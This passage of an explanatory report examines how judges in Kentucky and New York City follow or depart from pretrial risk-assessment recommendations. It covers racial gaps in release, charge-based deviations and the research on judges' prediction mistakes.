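| Also county population, and whether the county is rural | 2.8 | 1.8 |
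| Also county crime rates | 3.5 | 1.9 |

The estimate stayed between 2.8 and 3.9 points as Albright added other factors, none of which had a statistically significant effect of its own. It was no longer significant at the usual level after Albright added county population and rural status, mostly because its standard error more than doubled, while the estimate itself fell by about a quarter. Counties with many Black defendants tend to be more populous, and 94 judges are too few to separate the effects of the two.

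Judges in cities may still have responded less for reasons unrelated to race, such as heavier caseloads or local practices that were harder to change. Some of the difference might also come from how pretrial officers, who work in particular counties, presented the recommendation on the phone.

Albright also found no clear difference in response between judges who had recently faced an opponent and those who had run unopposed. This is slight evidence against the theory about blame, since concern about voters might be expected to affect the two groups differently. But a single election is a crude measure of how vulnerable a judge feels to voters, and an unopposed judge may still worry about attracting an opponent next time.

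Albright found that judges with more Black defendants responded less to the same advice, and that neither the judges' own characteristics nor the records of the people they had released explain why. The theory about blame is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself.

### How the effect changed over time

Albright's data end in June 2013, two years after the law took effect. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, had already studied House Bill 463 over a longer period in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. She used an interrupted time series, which projects an outcome's monthly trend from before a change and treats any sudden departure from it as the effect of the change. Her study measures the effect of the whole law, including the requirement to report the risk level,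 rather than the effect of the recommendation alone.

Stevenson found that the law changed bail decisions substantially but increased the share of defendants released before trial only slightly. This can happen because some people who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The Intercept reports that the law had a greater effect on low- and moderate-risk defendants, as one would expect if judges were responding to the recommendation.

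By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. A recommendation that judges can set aside in two words may lose its influence once it is no longer new. Kentucky had also replaced its risk tool in 2013, so the later years don't show what would have happened if the original scores had stayed. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that the effects of risk tools "depend crucially on how judges use them."

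Stevenson's results on race are similar to Albright's. According to Albright's summary, judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient about pretrial release after the law. When Stevenson allowed each circuit court to follow its own trend, the change in racial disparities disappeared.

That last result compares defendants within the same court, where Black and white defendants' chances of release changed by about the same amount. The law still affected racial inequality across the state. White defendants gained more overall because more of them lived where judges had become more lenient, while judges in some other counties carried on setting money bail.

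## Do New York City judges follow release recommendations equally for all races?

New York City judges do not follow release recommendations equally for all races, and the difference is largest in violent felony cases. From 2021 to 2023, judges followed a recommendation for release on recognizance in those cases for 43 percent of white defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 26 percent of Black defendants, although the city's tool had recommended release for nearly the same share of each group. These figures come from an October 2025 study by Goh and colleagues at the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research center at John Jay College. About half of the Black-white gap disappears when the researchers account for other recorded facts, such as criminal history and housing. It is less clear whether those facts justify that half of the gap.

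### How the city's tool works

A nonprofit agency under contract with the city interviews people in holding cells before their arraignment, the hearing at which a judge decides on release. It combines their answers with their state criminal record and gives a printed form to the judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer. Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for each fact that predicts a missed court date. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* lists eight such facts. (A bench warrant is an order that a judge issues when someone misses court.)

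| Fact about the person | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Last bench warrant: within 1 year / 1 to 2 years ago / 2 to 5 years ago | 6 / 4 / 3 |
| Two or more bench warrants in the last five years | 2 |
| Any conviction in the last year | 2 |
| Misdemeanor convictions in the last three years: one / two / three or more | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Felony conviction in the last ten years | 1 |
| Another case pending | 3 |
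| Less than three years in total at the last two addresses / no address | 2 / 5 |
| No phone number | 3 |

Someone with a pending case, a bench warrant from 18 months ago and a combined two years at their last two addresses would score 16. At that score, the recommendation is release on recognizance for a misdemeanor or nonviolent felony, but "consider all options" for a violent felony. At 19 or more, the recommendation is release for any charge, and at 11 or less it is never release.

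The cut-off is higher for violent felonies because the designers based it on judges' existing practice. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, 2020) explains that they wanted to recommend release for as many people as possible without increasing the number who miss court. For each level of charge, they looked for the score that would produce about as many missed court dates as judges' existing practice did. A single cut-off for all charges would have raised the projected number of missed dates in violent felony cases by 41 percent. The higher cut-off therefore reflects judges' past caution. It doesn't mean that people charged with violent felonies are less likely to return to court, and Goh and colleagues note that they return more often than other defendants.

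The designers also wanted to narrow the racial differences in the recommendations. *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), a brief by ideas42, the behavioral design firm that worked on the new form, reports that the version the city had used since 2003 recommended release for 41.1 percent of white, 35.6 percent of Latino and 31.7 percent of Black defendants. From 2021 to 2023, the shares were 85 percent for white, 88 percent for Hispanic and 87 percent for Black defendants. In violent felony cases, they were 77, 78 and 78 percent, in the same order.

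The recommendations also appear to be accurate. *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025) checked them against cases from 2022 and 2023. Of the people who were recommended for release and were free before trial, 90 percent attended every court date, as did 92 percent of those charged with violent felonies. The AUC was 0.796, higher than for any tool in the earlier review. Other research cited by Goh and colleagues found no link between race and court attendance in New York City, so differences in attendance are unlikely to explain why judges treat the groups differently.

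### What judges did in violent felony cases

Goh and colleagues focus on violent felonies because New York's bail reform, in force since January 2020, bars money bail in most other cases. Their data include 34,726 violent felony cases with a recommendation for release on recognizance. They count anyone of Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic, including Black Hispanic people. The middle row below is what remains after subtracting the other two rows.

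| Judge's decision | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Supervised release | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| Money bail or detention | 44% | 39% | 29% |

For every 100 defendants in each group, judges granted release on recognizance, the mildest decision, to 17 fewer Black defendants than white defendants, and set money bail or ordered detention for 15 more. They ordered supervised release at almost the same rate for each group.

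Most people who have bail set in New York now spend at least a few days in jail. Rempel, Lu and Monaghan (2026) report in *Bail Reform at Five Years* that in 2024 only 19 percent of people with bail set statewide had paid it within five days of arraignment, down from 36 percent in 2019. The median cash bail for a violent felony was $15,000.

### What the statistical controls do

The Black and white defendants in the table differ in more than race, so Goh and colleagues used a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each recorded fact changes the chance of a decision while the others stay the same. The model included the borough, year, type and class of charge, age, gender, criminal history, housing and access to a phone. With these held constant, Black defendants were 9 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released on recognizance, down from 17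 before the adjustment, and 6 points more likely to face bail, down from 15.

In an example with invented numbers, judges release 50 percent of defendants with no past warrant and 10 percent of those with one, regardless of race. If 40 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants have a past warrant, judges release 34 percent of Black defendants and 42 percent of white defendants. Controlling for warrants means comparing Black and white defendants with the same warrant history, which reduces the 8-point gap to zero.

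The controls cover nearly all of the facts that make up the score, so differences in scores can't explain much of the remaining 9-point gap. The gap is between people who would have about the same score, face the same broad type of charge, and appear in the same borough.

The cause of the other 8 points is less clear. Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give too much weight to criminal history and housing, which are more often a problem for Black defendants. However, they report the gap only with all controls included, so their results don't show how much of the drop comes from criminal history and housing and how much from the charge, the borough or gender. The charge could matter a great deal, because judges followed the recommendation in only 11 percent of firearm and weapons cases. If Black defendants faced more of those charges, that would explain some of the gap.

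### Do judges count criminal history and housing twice?

The score already takes points off for a past warrant or an unstable address, so a judge who reads the recommendation and then holds the same warrant against the person counts it twice. Goh and colleagues found signs of this. Among people recommended for release, judges followed the recommendation less often for those with past warrants, recent convictions or a pending case. They were roughly half as likely to follow it for people with no address as for people who had spent three years or more at their last two addresses.

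The actual difference in attendance is much smaller. According to the agency's latest figures, 96% of people with a score of 25 attend all their court dates. Someone whose only deduction is for having no address scores 20, and 83% of people with that score attend all their court dates.

Interviews with judges suggest how double counting could happen. Before the redesign, ideas42 interviewed 21 judges, nine prosecutors and five defense lawyers about the older form. Judges said they paid more attention to the facts on it than to the recommendation. They tended to form an impression from the papers and the courtroom, then look for reasons for or against release, rather than estimate a probability. Asked how likely someone should be to return to court before a judge releases them, one judge answered, "I have never thought about it that way." A judge who works like this would treat a past warrant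 as a reason to refuse release even if the score already accounted for it.

This may not be an error. People who score 19 miss more court dates than people who score 25, and a judge with a stricter cut-off than the official one would release fewer of the lower scorers without counting anything twice. In violent felony cases, judges granted release on recognizance to 39 percent of people who scored 25, 29 percent of those who scored 23 or 24, and 17 percent of those who scored 19 to 22. Either a strict cut-off or an exaggerated view of past warrants could produce that decline.

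Neither can explain the first of those figures, because people with a score of 25 have lost no points for warrants, convictions, pending cases or housing. Judges still denied 61 percent of them release on recognizance, so they must have been responding to something else, most likely the violent charge.

### Is it fair to control for them?

New York law requires judges to consider many factors, and amendments in 2022 extended three of them to all cases: past violations of protection orders, a history of using or possessing guns, and whether the current charge involves serious harm. A judge who looks beyond the risk score is therefore doing what the law requires, so comparing people with similar records and charges is a reasonable way to check whether judges treat similar cases alike.

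But the same law lets judges set bail only to assure the person's return to court, so a past warrant matters only to the extent that it makes a missed court date more likely. Suppose, in the invented example, that a warrant justified lowering the release rate from 50 to 40 percent rather than to 10. Judges would then release 46 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants. Warrants would justify only 2 points of the 8-point gap, and the other 6 would come from judges overreacting to them. Controlling for warrants removes all 8 points, including the 6 that are unjustified, which is the included variables bias that Arnold and colleagues describe.

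The 9-point gap is the better estimate of how differently judges treat Black and white defendants with similar records, housing and charges in the same borough. The 17-point gap is closer to the difference between Black and white defendants who are likely to return to court, since everyone in that comparison scored high enough for a release recommendation. It is not an exact measure, because Black defendants' scores could still be somewhat lower within that range, and the study does not report average scores.

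### What the data leave out

According to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment Forms* page, judges receive the form at arraignment. In its plan for validating the tool, the agency proposed sending trained observers to arraignments to record whether the judge or either lawyer mentioned the assessment. Goh and colleagues had no such observations, so they could measure how often judges' decisions matched the recommendations but not whether judges used the form.

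Judges' decisions may depend on factors other than the tool's recommendation. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Peterson, 2020) reports that in the tool's first four months, from November 2019 to March 2020, judges granted release on recognizance in 44 percent of violent felony cases where the tool recommended it. By 2021 to 2023 the rate was 30 percent, although the tool's points and cut-offs had not changed.

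Goh and colleagues also didn't know each defendant's exact charge, because the agency had grouped charges to protect people's identities. One group combined robbery, sex offenses, homicide and kidnapping, so two people in the same group could face very different accusations. If Black defendants tended to face the more serious charges within a group, the 9-point gap would be too large an estimate of how differently judges treat similar cases. The sample excludes murder and attempted murder because the agency makes no recommendation in those cases.

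The data include only the criminal history that the score uses, which is recent and comes only from New York State. A judge may also see a felony conviction from 12 years ago or hear about one in New Jersey.

Perhaps the most important omission is the prosecutor's request. Older research in the city found that prosecutors' requests strongly influence bail decisions. According to ideas42, the request can act as a starting point against which the judge weighs everything else, and a judge may feel a need to justify departing from it but not agreeing with it. If prosecutors ask for bail more often for Black defendants, judges who usually follow prosecutors' requests would produce a racial gap even if they ignored race themselves.

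### Differences between boroughs

With the controls in place, judges in the Bronx were 11 percentage points more likely than judges in Staten Island to follow a recommendation for release on recognizance, and judges in Brooklyn were 9 points more likely. Manhattan and Queens were in between. In Queens the rate for violent felonies fell from 38 percent in 2021 to 27 percent in 2023, while in Staten Island it rose from 26 to 35 percent.

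In Kentucky, most of the racial gap came from differences between judges or counties. In New York City's violent felony cases, differences between boroughs can't explain most of the gap. Over the three years, the share of release recommendations that judges followed for violent felonies ranged from 27 percent in the Bronx and Manhattan to 33 percent in Brooklyn and Staten Island. If judges in each borough treated all races alike, every group's citywide rate would fall within that range, and the gap could be no more than 6 points. The actual gap was 17 points, so most of it must arise within boroughs. It could still come partly from differences between individual judges in the same borough, which the study did not compare.

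### Newer data and changes to the tool

Goh and colleagues describe the tool as having seven factors, while the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's guide, updated in March 2026, lists eight. The agency has not added a factor, since Peterson's 2020 brief already refers to eight and the points are the same as in the original technical report. However, the attendance rate printed beside each score has changed, as the agency's *Updating the Data* (2026) announced. The rate rose from 93% to 96% for a score of 25, but fell from 71% to 62% for scores from 12 to 15 and from 42% to 30% for scores from 0 to 3. The new rates make a somewhat stronger case for releasing people with high scores than the rates judges saw during the study.

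Staff at the state's Office of Court Administration commented on a draft of the 2025 study, but the courts do not appear to have responded publicly. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) quotes Michael Rempel, one of the study's authors, calling for more training for judges and saying that "we found limited reliance on it in felony cases." The study could measure only how often judges' decisions agreed with the recommendations, not whether judges relied on them.

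The racial gap persisted in 2024. According to Rempel and colleagues, judges in the city set bail or ordered detention in violent felony cases at a rate 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants and 9 points higher for Hispanic defendants than for white defendants. The 10-point gap does not show an improvement on the earlier 15 points, because it covers all violent felony cases, not just those with a recommendation for release.

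In 2019, the city used the old form for almost the whole year, and it recommended release much more often for white defendants. The city later made its recommendations almost equal across races, but Rempel and colleagues found that the racial gap in bail and detention for violent felonies was nearly the same in 2024 as in 2019. Bail reform and the pandemic also changed the courts in those years, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new tool.

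## For which charges do judges deviate most?

New York City judges deviate most from release recommendations in violent felony cases, and most of all when the charge involves a gun or another weapon. Goh and colleagues compared how often judges followed recommendations across the three main levels of charge from 2021 to 2023. The last column below comes from the city agency's own check of its tool on cases from 2022 and 2023. It covers people who were recommended for release and were free before trial.

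| Charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance | Judges followed that recommendation | Attended every court date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% | 90% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 86% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 92% |

The rates also vary widely among violent felonies. Judges followed the recommendation in 48 percent of assault cases but only 11 percent of firearm and weapons cases. From 2021 to 2023, the rate fell from 14 to 10 percent for weapons charges and from 31 to 27 percent for burglary.

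Judges often denied release on recognizance to people charged with violent felonies, even those with the best risk scores. They granted it to 39 percent of people with a violent felony charge and the top score of 25, but to more than 70 percent of people with a misdemeanor charge and a score of only 19 or 20. People with the top score are much more likely to attend all their court dates.

Judges were 53 percentage points less likely to follow the tool's recommendation for a violent felony than for a misdemeanor. The gap was still 52 points after adjusting for the borough and for defendants' records, housing and demographics. New York's bail law may explain some of the gap, because judges cannot set money bail in most misdemeanor cases. But they can still order supervised release, and they rarely did so when the tool recommended release on recognizance for a misdemeanor.

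### Does a serious charge make someone less likely to return to court?

New York judges can set bail only to secure a person's return to court, so the seriousness of a charge should matter only if it affects attendance. Intuitively, it might, since a person facing ten years in prison has more reason to flee than a person facing a fine.

The evidence mostly contradicts this argument. Goh and colleagues find that people in New York who face violent felony charges are more likely than other defendants to return to court, even after controlling for other factors, and studies elsewhere in the country have found the same. Felony weapons charges in particular are associated with better attendance, while burglary, robbery and petit larceny charges are associated with worse attendance. Judges therefore deviate most often for a type of charge that, if anything, predicts better attendance.

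The Vera Institute of Justice's *Risk levels are more predictive than charge severity* reports a similar pattern in New Orleans, where 11 percent of people charged with the most violent crimes missed court, about the same share as people charged with low-level felonies such as theft. Risk level predicted missed court dates much better than the charge did.

These comparisons are uncertain because nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people with a violent felony charge and a release recommendation are free before trial (an invented share), and that 8 percent of them miss a court date. If the other 30 would have missed court at a rate of about 15 percent, the whole group would do as badly as people charged with misdemeanors, 10 percent of whom miss a date. So if judges are good at spotting the people who would flee, violent felony defendants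 might be no better than average at returning. Supervised release may also have improved attendance for some of them. But judges treat violent felony defendants as a clearly worse risk, and for that to be true, the difference between detained and released people would have to be much larger.

The law requires judges to consider court attendance, but also other factors, such as serious harm and a history with guns, that can support a different decision. A judge who refuses unconditional release in a gun case may be considering one of these other factors, even if it has no known link to attendance.

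### Where the law lets judges consider danger

A deviation can be easier to defend in some states than in others. APPR's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* explains that every state's detention law rests on flight risk, danger to the community, or both. Where danger counts, a judge can consider how serious a new crime might be as well as how likely it is.

Suppose one defendant is charged with shoplifting and has a 30 percent chance of a new arrest, probably for more shoplifting. Another is charged with shooting at someone and has a 10 percent chance of any new arrest and a 3 percent chance of another shooting. A score that predicts any new arrest would rank the first defendant as the greater risk, but a judge might reasonably worry more about the second, and so deviate from the score without disputing its prediction.

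Violence is rare and hard to predict, which weakens this reasoning. If the judge detained everyone like the second defendant, 97 of every 100 would not have shot anyone if released. Most people the Public Safety Assessment flagged for violence in New Mexico had no new violent offense on record.

Still, some judges may learn something useful from the charge. Angelova and colleagues found that certain judges' decisions were more accurate than an algorithm's recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study, these judges were significantly less likely than others to release people accused of violence against an adult. The study included only 62 judges, and this difference doesn't prove that caution about violent charges made these judges more accurate.

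Even in states that recognize danger as a reason for detention, danger alone is not enough. APPR notes that a judge can order detention only if the person or the charge meets criteria in state law, and in some states the only qualifying charges are capital offenses. Defendants who don't meet the criteria have a right to release. In the federal detention process that the Supreme Court approved in 1987, the government must also prove the need for detention by clear and convincing evidence at a hearing. A serious charge may lead to that hearing, but it is not supposed to determine the outcome.

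*Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness* (Gouldin 2016) argues that judges, statutes and many risk tools conflate the risk that a defendant will miss court with the risk that they will commit a crime. Kentucky's old tool, for example, gave a single total for both, so a judge who heard "moderate risk" could not tell which one was meant.

### How charges enter the recommendation itself

Many courts base the recommendation on both the defendant's risk score and the charge, so a more serious charge can lead to a stricter recommendation even if the score is no worse. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Department of Justice, describes the usual method, a matrix that gives a recommendation for each combination of risk and charge severity.

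New York City's higher cut-off for violent felonies has a similar effect, but only for people who score from 12 to 18. Judges also deviate most often for these charges, so a violent charge counts against a defendant in both the recommendation and the judge's decision.

*Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, a study that compared the matrices courts use, found that they gave more weight to the current charge than to the risk assessment. It estimates that risk assessments probably explain only 20 to 36 percent of the variation in decisions if judges follow the matrices about as often as they usually do. The study warns that this may limit how well the tools can help courts manage risk.

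Charge rules also make it difficult to compare deviation rates between places. In New York City, judges follow the recommendation to release on recognizance in 11 percent of firearm cases. If the city instead recommended against release on recognizance in every firearm case, judges would follow the recommendation 89 percent of the time without changing any of their decisions. A city with few deviations may have judges who trust the risk score, or it may have a rule that already matches what judges would do about serious charges.

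### Do judges misjudge risk because of the charge?

The best-known evidence that charges distort judges' sense of risk comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). The paper uses records of New York City arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision on pretrial release. These arrests took place before the city redesigned its risk assessment tool and the state limited money bail.

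The researchers trained a machine learning algorithm on what released defendants went on to do, mainly whether they missed court. The algorithm builds a long series of simple decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. It then predicts every defendant's risk, which the researchers could compare with the judges' decisions.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges did not detain defendants in order of risk, starting with the riskiest. Among high-risk defendants, release rates hardly changed as predicted risk increased. Stricter judges detained more people than lenient ones, but they picked the additional people from all levels of risk.

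The current charge helps explain why judges deviate from risk predictions. Judges tended to treat low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious, and they were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, such as a misdemeanor. Suppose one defendant is charged with robbery and has no record, while another is charged with shoplifting and has missed court four times in the past year. The first is probably more likely to return to court, but judges were inclined to detain defendants like the first and release those like the second.

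The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that this may be an example of availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. An alleged robbery is more vivid than a list of old warrants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this explanation as speculation, and the decision data can't confirm it because they don't record what the judges were thinking.

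Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. In simulations, following this model's predictions reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. This is probably because the model reproduced the judges' general habits but not their case-by-case variation, which suggests that much of that variation was noise.

This research compared judges with the researchers' own algorithm, not with the recommendation system the city had in those years, so it did not measure deviations from recommendations. It found that judges rank defendants differently from the algorithm, and that the charge accounts for part of the difference. This is a plausible explanation for the low rates at which judges followed recommendations in felony cases a decade later, but the research did not test it directly.

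### Mistaken predictions or stricter standards?

The judges may have understood the risks but held people with serious charges to a stricter standard. New York's narrow law makes this less likely, though judges may not follow the law's purpose exactly.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a way to tell the two apart. Suppose that a judge predicts accurately and releases anyone whose chance of missing court is below a cut-off, which the judge can set at any level. If we group defendants by predicted risk, then in every group, the people the judge releases should miss court at a rate no higher than the cut-off, and the people the judge detains would have missed court at a rate at or above it if released.

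If a judge predicts risk accurately and applies a single cut-off, no group of released people should miss court more often than any group of detained people would have. Suppose 45 percent of the people a judge released from the riskiest group missed court, while at most 30 percent of those the judge detained from a safer group would have. No single cut-off can explain both decisions, so the judge must have misjudged someone's risk.

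The rate for detained people is unknown, but near-random assignment lets researchers use more lenient judges' cases to calculate the highest it could be. The test also allows for judges knowing things that are not in the records, such as what the defendant said in court. A judge fails only if no possible hidden information about risk could explain the decisions.

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the same records Kleinberg and colleagues used. They looked at the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had decided at least 5,000. They ran the test several times, each time allowing judges different cut-offs for different kinds of defendants.

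| Judges may have separate cut-offs by | Judges who failed the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one cut-off for everyone) | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 8 of 25 |

These counts are corrected for the number of tests, since some judges would fail by chance. Without the correction, 14 of the 25 judges failed the version of the test that allowed for felony charges.

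The last row matters most because a judge who was stricter with everyone accused of a felony would pass that version of the test. Eight judges failed it, so general strictness in felony cases can't account for their decisions. More judges failed this version than the others, even though it gives them more freedom, probably because the researchers also had to divide defendants into different risk groups for each version.

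Concern about violence doesn't seem to explain the result either. At least a fifth of judges still failed in another version that let them attach separate importance to missed court dates, new arrests for nonviolent crimes and new arrests for violent ones.

The judges who made mistakes treated low-risk and high-risk defendants as more alike than they were. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' findings, since a judge who focuses too much on the charge will give too little attention to the facts that predict whether a defendant will appear in court.

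Rambachan and Ludwig stress that their conclusions depend on what the model allows judges to care about. The main limitation for this question is that the model has only two levels of charge. A judge who is strict about felony gun possession and relaxed about felony drug possession would have two cut-offs for felonies, and the test might count the difference as a prediction mistake. The study shows that some judges' decisions don't fit a simple rule of strictness for felonies, but it doesn't rule out strictness about particular charges.

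### Why judges set the score aside

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and observed hearings in one of those courts. Many of the judges thought it acceptable to depart from the risk score when a charge seemed serious. Several compared the score to a road marking or speed bump that drivers should normally respect but sometimes have to cross.

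Guns were a clear example. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, was worried about extended magazines, which let a gun hold more bullets than normal, and called them "straight up killing machines." Esthappan later watched the judge hear the case of a man with a low risk score and a battery charge that involved an extended magazine. As the public defender argued for release based on the score, Judge Garcia interrupted and ordered detention, saying that the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

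Judge Garcia also thought that the tool left out relevant facts, including juvenile records and whether there was a victim or a weapon. If a weapon makes a new violent crime more likely, the tool's prediction is incomplete without it. But the prediction may still be good if the weapon only makes the alleged crime more shocking, in which case the judge is reacting to something other than risk.

Judges also used the charge to justify leniency. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. The risk score was high because the person had a long criminal record, and the pretrial staff recommended electronic monitoring or the strictest available conditions if the person was released. The judge rejected the recommendation. On Kleinberg and colleagues' account, this might be a typical error, in which a judge treats a high-risk person leniently because the charge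 is minor. But the judge may have accepted that the person was likely to miss court and still thought that a tiny amount of crack did not warrant the restrictions.

Many judges felt similarly about charges they associated with poverty, and thought social services would address these better than punishment. Their sympathy did not always lead to release. One judge told Esthappan that her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere for homeless people to go, and that she used punitive measures more often than she wanted to. A defendant with such a charge might therefore get more leniency than the score suggests in one court, and less in another that lacks these services.

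Fear of publicity probably makes judges harsher when the charge is violent. Judges in one court talked about a "newspaper rule," meaning they did not want to read about today's decision in tomorrow's paper. Esthappan's account of these fears is close to Albright's theory about blame in Kentucky. The fears may also explain why guns have such a strong effect, because a shooting by a released defendant is much more likely to make the news than a missed court date.

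These interviews are good evidence of how judges explain themselves, but they can't show how common each reason is. The 27 judges were 44 percent of those who handled pretrial hearings in the four courts, and court administrators referred some of them. People also tend to remember striking cases, such as the one with the extended magazine, better than the routine ones that make up most of their work.

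### How charge-based deviations can create a racial gap

Judges who ignore race and respond only to the charge could still follow release recommendations less often for Black defendants, if Black defendants are more likely to face the charges that worry judges most.

We can estimate the size of this effect using New York City's real following rates for assault (48 percent) and weapons charges (11 percent). The mix of charges below is invented.

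| Defendants with a violent felony charge and a release recommendation | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share charged with assault | 50% | 80% |
| Share charged with a weapons offense | 50% | 20% |
| Share released on recognizance | 29.5% | 40.6% |

The racial gap is 11 percentage points, even though every judge treats Black and white defendants with the same charge identically. It equals the 30-point difference between Black and white defendants in the share facing weapons charges, multiplied by the 37-point difference between the two charges in how often judges follow the recommendation. If judges followed the recommendation equally often for both charges, there would be no gap, whatever the mix of charges.

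By Arnold and colleagues' standard, most or all of this gap would be unwarranted. In New York, defendants facing weapons charges attend court more reliably, so these charges give judges no reason to expect Black defendants to miss more court dates. In a state where judges may consider danger, whether the gap is warranted would depend on whether, and how strongly, a weapons charge predicts violence.

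It is unclear how much of New York City's actual gap arises in this way, because Goh and colleagues' study does not report the racial makeup of the people charged with each type of violent felony. Across all charges in the study's data, Black people were 52 percent of those charged but 23 percent of the city's population, and Hispanic people were 34 percent of those charged and 28 percent of the population.

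For weapons charges alone to produce the full 17-point gap in following rates, the share of Black defendants facing them would have to be 46 points higher than the share of white defendants (17 divided by 0.37), which seems implausibly large. The statistical controls, which include the type of charge, reduced the gap by 8 points. If weapons charges accounted for all of that reduction, the difference in shares would be about 22 points, which is more plausible.

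The level of the charge does not explain the rest of the racial gap well. Violent felonies in New York fall into classes from A, the most serious, to E. Goh and colleagues found no notable pattern in how racial differences in following rates varied between classes. The differences were somewhat smaller in class A and larger in class E, but very few people had charges in those two classes. If Black defendants did worse only because they faced more serious classes of charge, the gap should have largely disappeared within each class.

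Kleinberg and colleagues' finding suggests that judges who overreact to serious charges make their worst errors about low-risk people. Rambachan and Ludwig looked for the cases where judges' decisions departed furthest from any consistent cut-off. When they allowed judges to be stricter about felonies, the largest departure involved Black defendants for 13 of the 14 judges who failed the uncorrected test. When they allowed for race and age instead, the largest departure involved Black defendants for 9 of 12. In every case, the defendants were in either the lowest or the highest fifth of predicted risk.

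Judges may not always have been too harsh toward Black defendants, since a departure at the high end of the risk scale could involve releasing people who were very likely to miss court. Rambachan and Ludwig also measured each departure relative to its statistical uncertainty, which is usually smaller for larger groups. If a judge saw more Black defendants than white ones, mistakes about Black defendants would be easier to detect. The concentration is still striking, and it appeared even though the test let judges apply a different cut-off to each race.

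## Do the racial differences come from bias or from something else?

Racial bias is probably one cause of the differences, but nobody has measured how much it contributes to judges' deviations from risk predictions. The best evidence comes from New York City, where judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. Arnold and colleagues find signs that both racial bias and statistical discrimination contributed to that gap, but their study was not about risk scores. Experiments with court staff come closer to testing how people respond to a risk score, but they are small and use short written cases instead of hearings.

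### Five possible explanations

Suppose judges follow release recommendations for 70 percent of white defendants and 60 percent of Black defendants. One explanation is that some judges dislike Black defendants or believe a false stereotype about them. Economists call both racial bias, because in either case a Black defendant must pose a lower risk than a white defendant to be released.

Judges may also use race as a stand-in for risk. If Black defendants in a city miss court more often on average, a judge who knows this might predict a higher risk for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with the same record. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Even if the judge's predictions are accurate and the same risk cut-off applies to everyone, race still affects who is released. Arnold and colleagues point out that US law does not let judges discriminate by race even when race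 helps predict risk.

A gap can also arise without any judge thinking about race. Judges may respond to facts the tool leaves out, such as the presence of a gun, or give extra weight to facts it already counts, such as past warrants. Or the gap may arise because the judges who deviate most work where more Black defendants live, as in Kentucky. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Would changing only the person's race change the decision? | Would a gap remain between people with the same misconduct potential? | Would a gap remain among defendants before the same judge? |
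|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike or a false stereotype | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Race as a stand-in for risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facts the tool leaves out | No | A smaller one, if the facts predict misconduct | Yes |
| Extra weight on facts the tool counts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Different judges for different populations | No | Yes | No |

### New Yorkers with the same misconduct potential

Arnold and colleagues studied 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges decided between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released about 77 percent of white defendants and 70 percent of Black defendants before trial, a gap of 7.2 points. The gap was 6.8 points among defendants who came before the same court at about the same time, so differences between courts explain very little of it. Within those courts, 96 percent of judges released white defendants at a higher rate than Black defendants.

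Differences in risk explain an estimated 2.6 points of the 6.8-point gap. The researchers estimate that if judges had released everyone, 35 percent of white defendants and 44 percent of Black defendants would have committed pretrial misconduct. That leaves 4.2 points, or 62 percent of the gap, as unequal treatment. Under two other ways of estimating the misconduct rates, unequal treatment accounts for 79 percent of the gap.

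The estimated misconduct rates would have to be badly wrong for the unequal treatment to disappear. If the white rate was 35 percent, the Black rate would have to be about 52 percent. The highest Black rate consistent with the records is 54 percent, which assumes every detained Black defendant would have committed misconduct if released.

If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, the study understates how unequally judges treated the two groups. Arnold and colleagues found a similar gap when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

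The gap was about 1 point for property offenses, 5.5 points for drug offenses and 10.7 points for violent offenses, although the last estimate is imprecise. It was larger among strict judges and smaller among judges who saw a higher share of Black defendants. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges with more Black defendants responded less to the advice to release people.

### Racial bias or statistical discrimination?

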